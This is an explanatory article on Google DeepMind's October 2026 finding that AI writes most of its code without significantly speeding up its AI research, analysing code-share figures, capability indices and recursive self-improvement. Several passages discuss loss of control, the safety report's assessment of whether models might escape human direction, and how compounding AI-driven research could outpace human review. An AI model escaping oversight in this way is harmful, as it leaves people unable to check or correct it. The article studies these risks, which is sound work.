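# Google DeepMind's October 2026 finding that AI writes over 75% of its code without speeding up its research

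## What did Google announce in October 2026?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind, the lab that develops Google's Gemini models, published a safety report. AI was writing most of DeepMind's production code, but the lab found no significant speed-up in its AI research as a whole. The same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that AI development inside the company was accelerating and that its models had begun to help build their successors.

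Both statements concern Gemini 4 Argon, at that time Google's newest and strongest model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states the finding in a heading: "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". R&D is research and development, and "end-to-end" covers everything from a first idea to a finished model. The finding does not rule out faster work on single steps, or an overall gain too small to count as significant. The report gives a second finding two pages later: "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved."

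Brin made his remark at a roundtable on how Google developed Argon. He said researchers and models now work together on the next version, according to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Business Insider's coverage. The article also relays the safety report's passage on agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a code editor to work through a task over many steps. Agents now write most of the code that runs in Google's live systems and fix bugs in it, but a person must review every change before submission.

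### Argon's release and its rivals

Google had gone most of the year without a new large model. In early September, Shao (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that the company was falling further behind its rivals in the most capable models, even as it said it was close to AI that improves itself. Google had released four Flash models, which are smaller and faster, but still not the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro.

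On 30 September, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu announced Argon, a model for coding, office knowledge work and cyber defence, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Moon (2026) noted in Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* that Google had also trained it for creative writing. Only selected users had access at the time. Google planned to start with cybersecurity partners and to work with the US government on safety checks, according to BriefTea's *Google launches new AI model, Gemini 4 Argon with big improvements*, a digest of a CNBC report.

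Google made the model generally available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in a second post, *Gemini 4 Argon*. It released the safety report at the same time. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, set out the company's approach to the model's safety and security. Google shared the roundtable on 14 October, and Business Insider covered it on 15 October, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*谷歌布林重磅发声*, 2026). Brin had spoken before the release, since he mentioned that people had yet to see the launch video.

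On the day of the announcement, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Argon 53 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52. Google's previous model above the Flash class, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had scored 30, and the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 12 points below Argon.

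Argon's largest gains came in work that an agent does over many steps, which makes them relevant to automated research. On Terminal Bench 4, a test of command-line tasks, Argon scored 57%, 53 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-6 Astra and two of Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better. Argon was also less prone than its rivals to invent answers. Artificial Analysis measured its hallucination rate at 15%, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but Argon also answered fewer questions correctly, with an accuracy of 50% compared with 63%.

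The 23-point rise over Google's last large model is poor evidence that Google's research sped up in 2026. The two models are more than seven months apart, and judging whether progress was faster than before requires comparing that interval with earlier ones, measured on the same scale.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead. Artificial Analysis (November 2026) ranked it first in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and it was still first at the start of December. Faisal (2026) reported in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google also kept releasing models, with four versions of Gemini 4 (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November.

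### How a laboratory builds a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Building one involves several kinds of work that overlap and repeat. AI can help with all of them, to different degrees.

Researchers first decide what to change from the last model, which could be its architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the network), the mix of data it learns from, or the training method. An AI model can read the literature and propose dozens of variations. Judging which of them should get scarce computing time is harder, and a wrong choice sets the work back more than taking longer to decide.

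Engineers then turn the idea into code. They write programs that prepare the data, spread the calculation over many chips and record what happens. AI's part is easiest to see and count at this stage, because the company's records include every edit.

The team then tests the change in small experiments, training reduced versions of the model with and without it and comparing them, in the hope that what helps a small model will also help a big one. Agents can launch these runs, adjust the settings and read the results, but the runs still take up chips and hours even when an agent starts them.

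Changes that survive go into the large training run, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text, images and other data. The run can occupy many chips for weeks or months. AI can help by spotting faults and making the code more efficient, but once the run starts, researchers spend a lot of time waiting.

That run produces a model that is knowledgeable but not yet very useful. In post-training, the laboratory teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, partly with worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Existing models can produce the examples and grade the attempts. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on self-improvement for Gemini, described the effect in a post on X reported by 凤凰网, saying that people who need resources for post-training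 now ask for an allowance of Argon use instead of chips.

Staff evaluate the model throughout this process. They test its abilities, look for dangerous ones and use the results to decide whether to release it. AI can write test questions and mark answers, but it can also miss the same faults that its makers miss, which is one reason to keep people and outside testers involved.

Faisal says Google's models now help design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug. The list covers most of the process but doesn't show how much of each job the models do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides a useful scale for this by comparing AI's progress with an engineer's career. A beginner carries out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken button. A more experienced engineer is given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load,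 and works out the approach. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. An AI model could write nearly all of a laboratory's code at the beginner's level while people still set the entire research agenda.

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a trial in the middle of that scale. Argon worked unattended for 11 hours, looking for performance problems in a Google toolkit for building agents, which has about 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 files. It had a goal but had to find the causes of slowness itself, often in a different file from the symptom. The engineers accepted two of its optimizations, which cut the preparation time for long sessions by about 40% and made the package load 21% faster from a cold start. They rejected four others in review.

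This overnight work was useful, but it was software maintenance on a codebase with nearly 17,000 automated tests to catch mistakes, and people still had to sort the good proposals from the bad. There is no comparable set of tests for checking a new training method.

### Recursive self-improvement and its three claims

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps more with the next model. IT之家 describes the expected result as a flywheel, with each turn adding speed. The term covers three separate claims, and people use it for anything from a model that fixes bugs in its successor's code to a runaway process without human involvement.

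- Participation: AI does part of the work of making new AI.
- Speed-up: because of that help, AI research as a whole moves faster than it otherwise would.
- Compounding: each new model speeds up the work on its successor by more than the last one did.

Some invented figures illustrate the difference between AI participating in research, accelerating it, and compounding that acceleration. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months for each new model. If AI takes over much of the coding but the time saved goes into waiting for experiments, each model still takes twelve months, so AI participates without accelerating the research. If AI cuts the time to eight months and it stays there, research is 1.5 times as fast but doesn't keep speeding up. Under compounding, each model might cut the time for its successor by a third, so the intervals would be 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. If this continued forever,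 the intervals would add up to only 36 months. No laboratory could keep this up indefinitely, since training runs take time and chips are limited, but three or four rounds would be enough to overturn most plans for testing and regulation.

Each claim also needs its own evidence. A count of AI-written code can establish participation. Establishing a speed-up requires comparing the pace of research with what it would have been without the AI, after accounting for extra staff and chips. Establishing compounding requires showing that the speed-up keeps growing over several generations of models.

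Google states in its report's headings that there had been no significant overall speed-up and that AI does take part in AI development. If the first claim is right, strong compounding had not begun by October 2026 either, because there was no sizeable speed-up to compound. It could still begin with a later model. Brin claimed both that AI takes part in the work and that it accelerates it, and only the claim of acceleration is in tension with the report. By late November, Kavukcuoglu's position was closer to Brin's. According to Faisal, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in their faster release, though he did not claim that the loop runs on its own.

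### Why the difference matters

If AI only participates, it resembles earlier tools that made programmers more productive, and people can keep their usual pace in reviewing changes, testing the finished model and deciding whether to release it. Compounding would make those checks harder. With each round, people would have less time to study a model before it was used to develop the next one. And as AI took over more of the design, fewer people would know why a model turned out as it did.

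Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI*, describes a disagreement among observers. Some see the growing use of AI in labs as a sign that fully automated AI research is coming, and that capabilities will improve rapidly while people understand the systems less. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Heavy use of AI for coding is compatible with both views, so a measurement of the overall pace of research is stronger evidence than another figure for how much code AI writes.

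Google treats the question as a safety issue and put the finding in the report's chapter on loss of control, beside its assessment of whether its models might escape human direction. Industry leaders have publicly raised the same concern. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced a statement whose backers include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so society may need a way to gain time.

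In the week of Argon's release, the company Gladstone AI published interviews with researchers, mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Most of them expected recursive self-improvement (RSI) to begin within three to twelve months, 凤凰网 reported. If RSI means only that AI takes part in developing AI, it had already begun at Google, so the forecast is informative only if the researchers meant faster research or improvements that compound.

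## What does "AI writes more than 75% of the code" count?

The figure counts code that AI drafted and engineers then reviewed, which makes up more than 75% of the code Google DeepMind puts into production. It shows that AI takes part in the work, but how much is uncertain, because Google has not published a definition for the company-wide shares it has quoted since 2024.

### What goes into the count

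"Production code" usually means code that runs in live products and systems. Researchers also write a lot of code that never runs there, such as scripts that launch an experiment, plot its results or try out an idea. If Google's count leaves those scripts out, the 75% describes the software around the research better than the research itself. It is also unclear whose code the figure covers. The safety report's finding concerns Google DeepMind, but 凤凰网's account refers to live systems across Google.

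The company-wide figures cover new code only. If a company had 100 million lines of old code and added 10 million in a year, with AI writing 75% of the additions, AI would have written less than 7% of the total.

Google does not disclose whether it counts characters, lines or whole code changes. A code change, also called a pull request, is a set of edits that an engineer or an agent submits for review together. The choice of unit can change the result. Suppose AI wrote three quarters of the lines in each of ten changes. Its share is 75% if Google counts lines, 0% if it counts only changes written entirely by AI, and 100% if it counts changes written mostly by AI. Google also does not disclose how it counts AI drafts that engineers partly rewrite, or whether it includes autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a line as an engineer types, along with the work of agents.

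The company did once publish a formula, for autocomplete alone. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, defined the share this way:

AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

The formula excludes text that an engineer pastes from elsewhere. By this measure, AI's share had reached 50% by June 2024. But that October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2024), told investors that AI generated "more than a quarter" of new code. AI's share is unlikely to have fallen by almost half in four months, so the two figures are probably based on different measures.

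Pasted text could account for the gap. If an engineer adds 100 characters, with 25 from autocomplete, 25 typed and 50 pasted, the formula gives 50%, although AI supplied only a quarter of the new text. Google has not said whether this is the reason.

### From a quarter to three quarters

Pichai's statement gave the first in a series of company-wide figures. Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) traced the series up to Pichai's announcement at a Google conference on 22 April 2026. Between that first statement and the April announcement, Roo Code's *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) quoted a more specific description from Google's Paige Bailey.

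| Date | AI's share | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 25% | New code that engineers reviewed and accepted | Pichai |
| April 2025 | About 30% | New code | Kanchwala |
| Autumn 2025 | About 50% | New code | Semafor |
| January 2026 | More than 50% | Code checked in each week that passed review and stayed in place | Roo Code |
| April 2026 | 75% | New code that engineers approved | Kanchwala |
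| October 2026 | More than 75% | Production code at Google DeepMind | Google |

Google's wording barely changed between 2024 and April 2026. When Google gave AI's share of new code, it nearly always added that engineers had reviewed, accepted or approved the code. In a post about how staff use AI, Google said a little more loosely that AI "helps generate" 30% of new code, which could include code that a person and an AI model wrote together.

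The work behind the figures changed much more. In 2024, autocomplete was the most popular use of AI in programming. Semafor reported that by April 2026 Pichai was calling the company's way of working "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents. The 2024 formula makes little sense for that kind of work, because AI's share is automatically 100% when an agent writes a whole file and nobody types anything. Google has not said whether it changed its method or applied the old one to this very different activity.

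The share is clearly rising, but it's uncertain how fast. It took about a year to go from a quarter to a half. The figure was still 50% when the blog post *The 50% Question* (2026) discussed it at the start of February 2026, and less than three months later it was 75%. Agents may have spread through the company that quickly, but the jump could also have come from a change in how the figure is measured, or from the earlier figure being out of date.

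A rising share also doesn't show whether people write less code. Suppose people and AI each write 50 lines. AI's share rises to 75% if people drop to 25 lines and AI writes 75, which means AI has replaced half of the human coding. The share also rises to 75% if people still write 50 lines and AI writes 150. AI has then replaced no human coding, and the company has twice as much code to review and maintain. Google has not published the totals needed to tell these cases apart.

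"AI" doesn't have to mean Google's own models, either. Engineers there use Gemini for these tasks, but Google also allowed some DeepMind employees to use Claude Code, a coding agent from its competitor Anthropic, according to The Decoder's report on the April figure. This matters for recursive self-improvement because Gemini isn't helping to build its own successor when Claude writes code for a new Gemini model, even though AI is still helping to build AI.

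### How many changes agents make

Another pair of figures comes closer to measuring how much AI does without human help. According to press accounts of the safety report, agents made 7.5% of code changes in April 2026 and 11.9% in September. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

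The 88% is probably the remainder, since 100 minus 11.9 is 88.1. Accounts differ on whether these are percentages of all code changes or only of those that agents wrote. If they refer to all changes, as Decrypt reports, agents made about 12 in every 100 without a person steering or contributing. If they refer only to changes that agents wrote, the overall share is smaller. For example, if agents wrote half of all changes, they would have made about 6 in every 100 on their own.

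Even those changes went through human review, and the number depends heavily on what counts as AI-written. On the code-hosting site GitHub, more than 40% of pull requests in September began with an agent's first draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), but a person may have guided later edits to any of them or rewritten them.

It may seem odd that AI writes over 75% of the code while agents make only about 12% of the changes. The two fit together if AI also writes most of the code in the changes that people steer. Suppose there are 100 changes of 100 lines each:

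- The total is 10,000 lines, and AI wrote 75% of them, or 7,500.
- Agents wrote 12 changes entirely by themselves, which accounts for 1,200 of those lines.
- The other 6,300 AI-written lines must be in the remaining 88 changes, which have 8,800 lines in all.
- AI therefore wrote about 72% of the lines in the changes that people steered or contributed to.

On these numbers, a person was guiding the work for 84% of the code AI wrote. Usually, an engineer would decide what to change and an AI model would write most of the code.

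The calculation assumes that the 75% is a share of lines, that all changes are the same size, and that both figures cover the same code over the same period. It also assumes that the 12% is a share of all changes and that those changes contain no human-written lines. The result is not very sensitive to the size of the changes. If the agents' changes were twice as long as the others, AI would still have written 68% of the lines in the rest. If they were about ten times as long, that share would fall to 41%. A mismatch in coverage would be more serious, because combining shares from different parts of Google would make the result meaningless.

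The agents' share is also the more useful one to follow. The AI-written share can rise by at most a third from 75%, even if the models become much more independent. The agents' share grew by more than half in five months and has far more room to grow. Two measurements are too few for a forecast, though. Agents will make half of all changes in about three and a half years if their share keeps gaining 0.9 percentage points a month, or in about 16 months if it keeps growing by the same proportion each month.

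### Time saved and value

Google's earliest figures already show that the share of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much time it saves. In 2022, Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* described a trial of autocomplete with more than 10,000 of the company's developers. AI completed about 3% of the code, and an accepted single-line suggestion averaged 21 characters, but developers took 6% less time for each round of coding. In 2026, AI wrote over 75% of the code, and Google found no significant speed-up in its AI research. The two results don't conflict, because a round of coding is much smaller than a research program.

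AI can also raise its share by writing longer code. If an engineer writes 100 lines and an AI model does an equally large job in another 100, the AI's share is 50%. If the model uses 300 lines for the same job, its share is 75%. The software does no more than before, but the reviewer has three times as much AI-written code to read.

Bailey's description covers only code that passed review and stayed in place, so a draft that an engineer rejects takes up time without lowering AI's share. Engineers rejected most of Argon's proposals in the overnight trial.

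Rejections are common outside Google too. Nick Arcolano of Jellyfish, which has data on 250,000 developers, said in a Tessl podcast (2026) that reviewers merge, or accept into the shared code, about 80% of the pull requests that people write but only about 60% of those that AI generates. Teams using AI submit about twice as many pull requests. As a rough illustration, a team that used to submit 100 changes of its own would have merged 80. If it now submits 200, all from AI, it merges 120. Its output rises by half, but it has to review twice as many changes and rejects four times as many. Arcolano also found that experienced engineers could not manage more than four agents at once, which limits how far a team can expand this way. Google's merge rates may differ.

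Pichai did give one direct measurement of time. According to The Decoder, he said that agents and engineers together completed a complex code migration (moving software from one system or version to another) six times as fast as was possible a year earlier. This is more informative about speed than any percentage of code written by AI, but it is a single task that Google chose to publicize, and Semafor considered such claims nearly impossible to check. Migrations also tend to suit AI better than research does, because engineers know in advance what the finished code should do.

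*The 50% Question* calls Google's percentage an "input metric" and argues for measuring results instead. Its suggestions include tracking technical debt, the future work a team creates when it accepts code that runs but is hard to maintain. It also argues that Google is unlikely to have published the figure without first seeing faster releases and steady quality. That inference is generous, because Google sells AI coding tools and so has a commercial reason to publicize a high share whether or not its own work has become faster.

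*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single measure of automation in AI research is enough. It cites Google's 50% as a sign of how widely developers have adopted AI, but recommends that companies also record how researchers divide their time, how many researchers there are, how much of the budget goes to computing instead of people, and how often errors in AI's work get past human review. Records of researchers' time would help most with the gap in Google's figures, because AI's share of the code can be three quarters whether engineers spend the hours they save on checking that code or on new experiments.

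## How did Google DeepMind measure the speed of its own progress?

Google DeepMind gave each model a single score for overall ability, the General Capability Index (GCI), and measured how quickly the scores rose. Decrypt reported that they rose at a steady rate. If AI were speeding up research, the monthly gains should have grown. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute (the processing capacity for training and experiments) and more organizational investment.

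This approach measures the models the research produces, regardless of who or what did the work, so it avoids the problems with counting AI-written code. However, it is difficult to compare models released years apart, because they have rarely taken the same tests.

### Why one benchmark can't show the pace

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Most are informative only for a short time. A new benchmark may be so hard that every model scores close to zero. Within a few years, or even months, the best models get nearly everything right, and the benchmark is "saturated", meaning that it can no longer measure improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give an example of each problem. Two early OpenAI models, GPT and GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2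 was much better. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would probably both get almost full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning.

Between those extremes, scores can rise very fast, as Google's did on Terminal Bench 4 with Argon. But a jump like this can happen without any change in the pace of research. If the underlying ability of a series of models rose by the same amount every year, their scores on one benchmark might be 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. The yearly gains of 22, 46 and 22 percentage points would look like a speed-up followed by a slowdown.

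### How an index puts models on one scale

Press accounts of the safety report give the GCI's results but not its formula. The closest published method comes from Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. DeepMind also funded the work. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is based on this method and combines many public benchmarks into one score. The GCI probably works similarly, but its details may differ, and one GCI point is not equal to one ECI point.

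Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The slope, α, sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula resembles those that exam designers use to compare people who took different tests.

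An invented example shows how this connects models from different years. Two benchmarks each have an α of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

- An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 0.
- A later model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 2. It also scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which means that the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 3.
- The newest model took only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, so its ability is 4.

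The newest model is therefore 4 points above the oldest. They have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared because the model in between was tested on both benchmarks. The formula also estimates the missing results. The newest model would score 98% on the easy benchmark, and the oldest would score 5% on the hard one. If the next model had an ability of 5, it would be one point above the newest on the common scale, and its score would be about one percentage point higher on the easy benchmark and 15 higher on the hard one.

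Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so overlaps matter a great deal. They left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks.

They gave the computer no release dates or figures for how much compute each model used. When they later plotted the abilities of the leading models by date, the points lay roughly along a straight line. The method did not assume a straight line, so a change of pace could also have shown up.

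The single number summarizes models' results fairly well, accounting for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But it doesn't show which kinds of tasks each model does better on. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, and Gemini models did better than predicted on one that uses images. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's Astra an overall ECI of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. A company that chose different benchmarks could get a different ranking.

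### What a point means

The zero on such a scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted benchmark scores the same. Ratios between ability scores are therefore meaningless, and a model with a score of 3 isn't three times as capable as a model with a score of 1. Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

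Differences in points are meaningful. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, one extra point multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.7, so a model at 50% would rise to 73%. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, the same point would raise the model's benchmark score more.

Ho and colleagues suggest two ways to interpret a point on their scale. One point is roughly the improvement from GPT-4, which has an ability of 1.60, to GPT-5, which has 2.65. They also compared abilities with time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. They estimate that a model with one more point of ability has a time horizon about 40 times as long. Neither conversion applies to the GCI, even though its scores happen to fall in a similar range.

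### Google's result

According to press accounts, the GCI covers 123 models and 92 benchmarks, and the trend has risen by about 0.1 points a month since late 2024. The reported scores are about 0.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, and 3.3 for Argon.

These figures are consistent with one another if the score for Gemini 1.5 Pro belongs to the version that Google released in September 2024:

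- The rise from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash is 2.9 − 0.5 = 2.4 points.
- The time between them is 24 months.
- The average pace is 2.4 ÷ 24 = 0.1 points a month.

If the score is for the original February 2024 version, the average falls to about 0.08. The pace could still have been 0.1 from late 2024 if progress was slower before then.

If Gemini 3.8 Flash was on the trend, the expected score for October 2026 was about 3.0. Argon scored 0.3 points higher, a lead equal to three months of normal progress. Since the published scores are approximate, the true lead could be from two to four months.

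Google based its finding of no significant acceleration on how fast the index rose. AI wrote much more of Google's code in 2026 than in 2024. If that had made the whole research process much faster, the index should have risen faster too, but up to September it had not.

A large speed-up would have been easy to see. If Google's pace had doubled to 0.2 points a month in April 2026, the expected scores would have been about 3.4 instead of 2.9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, and 3.6 for Argon in October. A smaller or more recent speed-up would be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation between models.

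### Is more compute a plausible explanation for Argon?

A laboratory can build a better model by finding better methods or by using more compute to train it. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and estimated how much additional compute raises ability. They then estimated that better methods account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 points that leading models gain in ability each year, and that compute and other factors account for the rest. These estimates are rough, and the figure for methods could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

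The same estimates suggest how much compute Google's explanation would require. Three months of industry progress is about 0.14 points on the scale of Ho and colleagues. To gain that much from compute alone, a laboratory would need to train with about 2.3 times as much compute as it otherwise would have. The figure ranges from two to three times across the three families of Meta models they studied. This increase is large but plausible for a company of Google's size, especially since the previous model on the trend was one of its smaller Flash models. Some of Argon's lead could reflect its larger size.

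Argon also uses a lot of compute when it answers. Artificial Analysis found that it produced an average of 62,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Longer reasoning often improves benchmark scores, so it may have helped Argon beat the trend if earlier Gemini models produced less text on the benchmarks in the GCI.

Organizational investment is harder to assess. It could mean more staff, closer coordination between teams or a higher priority for the project. Any of these could speed up research without help from AI, so Google's explanation is compatible with its finding. But Kavukcuoglu, one of Google's leaders, later also credited recursive self-improvement.

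### The industry's trend bent in 2024

In Epoch's index, progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed in 2024, though the date and size of the change depend on how researchers divide the data.

| Measure | Change of pace | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability on the original scale | April 2024 | 0.35 points a year | 0.69 points a year | Ho and colleagues |
| ECI, all leading models | April 2024 | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year | Epoch AI |
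| ECI, reasoning models compared with others | September 2024 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | Epoch AI |

The first two rows come from nearly the same test, on different scales. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, let the computer choose its date, and compared the slopes. The second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first, just short of their threshold of two for an acceleration. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, the test detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

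Other measurements also suggest an acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI found that the time horizons published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. It again found a clear acceleration around that time when it tested four measures of AI capability. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, since the available measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics.

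The likely cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and laboratories put much more effort into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on three science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from about ten times more compute in initial training. A new method can therefore bend the line upward by itself, so an upward bend at Google would not have proved that AI had caused it.

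The GCI trend starts in late 2024, after the industry had already sped up. So "no significant acceleration" means that Google had not moved beyond this faster pace, and a comparison with 2023 could give a quite different result.

The industry's line follows whichever model is best at the time, so it can also hide differences between companies. In November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) looked at the laboratories separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. On this reading, the 2024 bend in the industry's line came mainly from OpenAI, which held the lead for a while afterward. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's later bend could have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale training in reasoning, and that coding agents may not be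 needed to explain it.

A company that wants to know whether its research has sped up therefore needs a trend line for its own models, as Google had with the GCI. Epoch's scores allow a limited outside check. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 that November, a rate of just under 15 points a year. This is close to the industry's pace since 2024 and fits Google's account of steady progress, but the comparison covers only two models and ends almost a year before Argon.

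Since then, the industry's best scores have risen above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and growth of 14 points a year from there would have reached about 169 by November 2026. Fable 5.2 was about five points above that, or four months ahead. If the trend starts from the slightly earlier o1-mini instead, the lead is six months. Both leads are somewhat larger than Argon's lead over Google's own trend.

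Bogaart and colleagues raise the possibility that AI's contributions to research are speeding up progress, but they call Fable's score "just one data point". The scores are also uncertain enough to matter here. Epoch's earlier figure for Astra was 166, three points below its November figure, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress. Between the two, Epoch adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* to give better estimates of uncertainty. The switch moved scores by only about one point on average, so it may not account for the whole difference. A lead of three or four months in one model could be the start of faster progress or an unusually good release, and the next few models should make it clearer which.

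## Could a real speed-up have escaped the measurement?

A small or recent speed-up could easily have gone undetected, but a doubling that lasted for most of 2026 would have shown up in the measurement unless something else was slowing Google's research at the same time.

### How large a speed-up would show

If the normal pace is 0.1 points a month, a speed-up adds this much to the General Capability Index (GCI):

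extra points = 0.1 × (speed − 1) × months

A speed of 1 is the old pace and a speed of 2 is twice that.

| Speed of research | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 50% faster | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

A 20% speed-up would be valuable to a laboratory, but after six months it would barely show in the scores. The reported scores have one decimal place, so rounding alone can change the gap between two models by up to 0.1 points. Choosing the earlier version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as the starting point also changes the average pace since 2024 by more than the speed-up would.

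Argon scored 0.3 points above the trend, the lead that would result from three months of research at double the old speed or six months at one and a half times the old speed. The trend stood at about 2.4 in April 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2.9 in September, a gain of 0.5 points in five months, which is the normal pace. Argon scored 3.3 in October, a gain of 0.9 points in six months, which is 1.5 times the normal pace. The two scores are therefore consistent with anything from no speed-up since April to a speed-up of about 50%, and Google's conclusion depends on having a good reason to discount Argon's score.

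A similar index at Anthropic shows how much such results can vary with the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that scores there had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1, which could pass for no significant acceleration, to 2.9. A similar range for the GCI would be more useful than a verdict on significance, because it would show how large a speed-up is still consistent with the scores.

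### Does compute explain Argon's lead?

Google attributes the lead to more compute and organizational investment. To check the compute explanation, an outsider would need to know how much more compute went into Argon than into earlier models, and how many GCI points that increase normally adds. Google's safety report spends about two pages on the finding, and the press does not appear to have reported either number.

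Some circumstantial evidence supports this. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had started pre-training (the large training run) for Gemini 4 by July 2026 and that month called it its "most ambitious" so far. Such a run probably used an unusually large amount of compute, though we can't tell from the phrase whether the increase was 20% or tenfold.

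Even with exact figures, the effects of compute and better methods are hard to separate. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Transformers used compute 6.3 times as efficiently as LSTMs in small training runs, and 26 times as efficiently in runs 30 times as large. A laboratory that trains a bigger model can therefore get more out of methods it already had, and that gain comes partly from the compute and partly from the methods.

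AI help can also look like extra compute. If agents make the training code more efficient, the same chips do more training in the same time. Google might count this gain as more compute, although AI research produced it.

Organizational investment is a weaker explanation because nobody has quantified it. It can account for any part of the lead that compute doesn't explain, whether that is 0.05 points or 0.25. If Google counts every model on the trend as evidence against acceleration and attributes every model above it to extra investment, no score could count as evidence of a speed-up. Google could avoid this by predicting the next model's score from its planned compute before testing it. A score above the prediction would then need another explanation.

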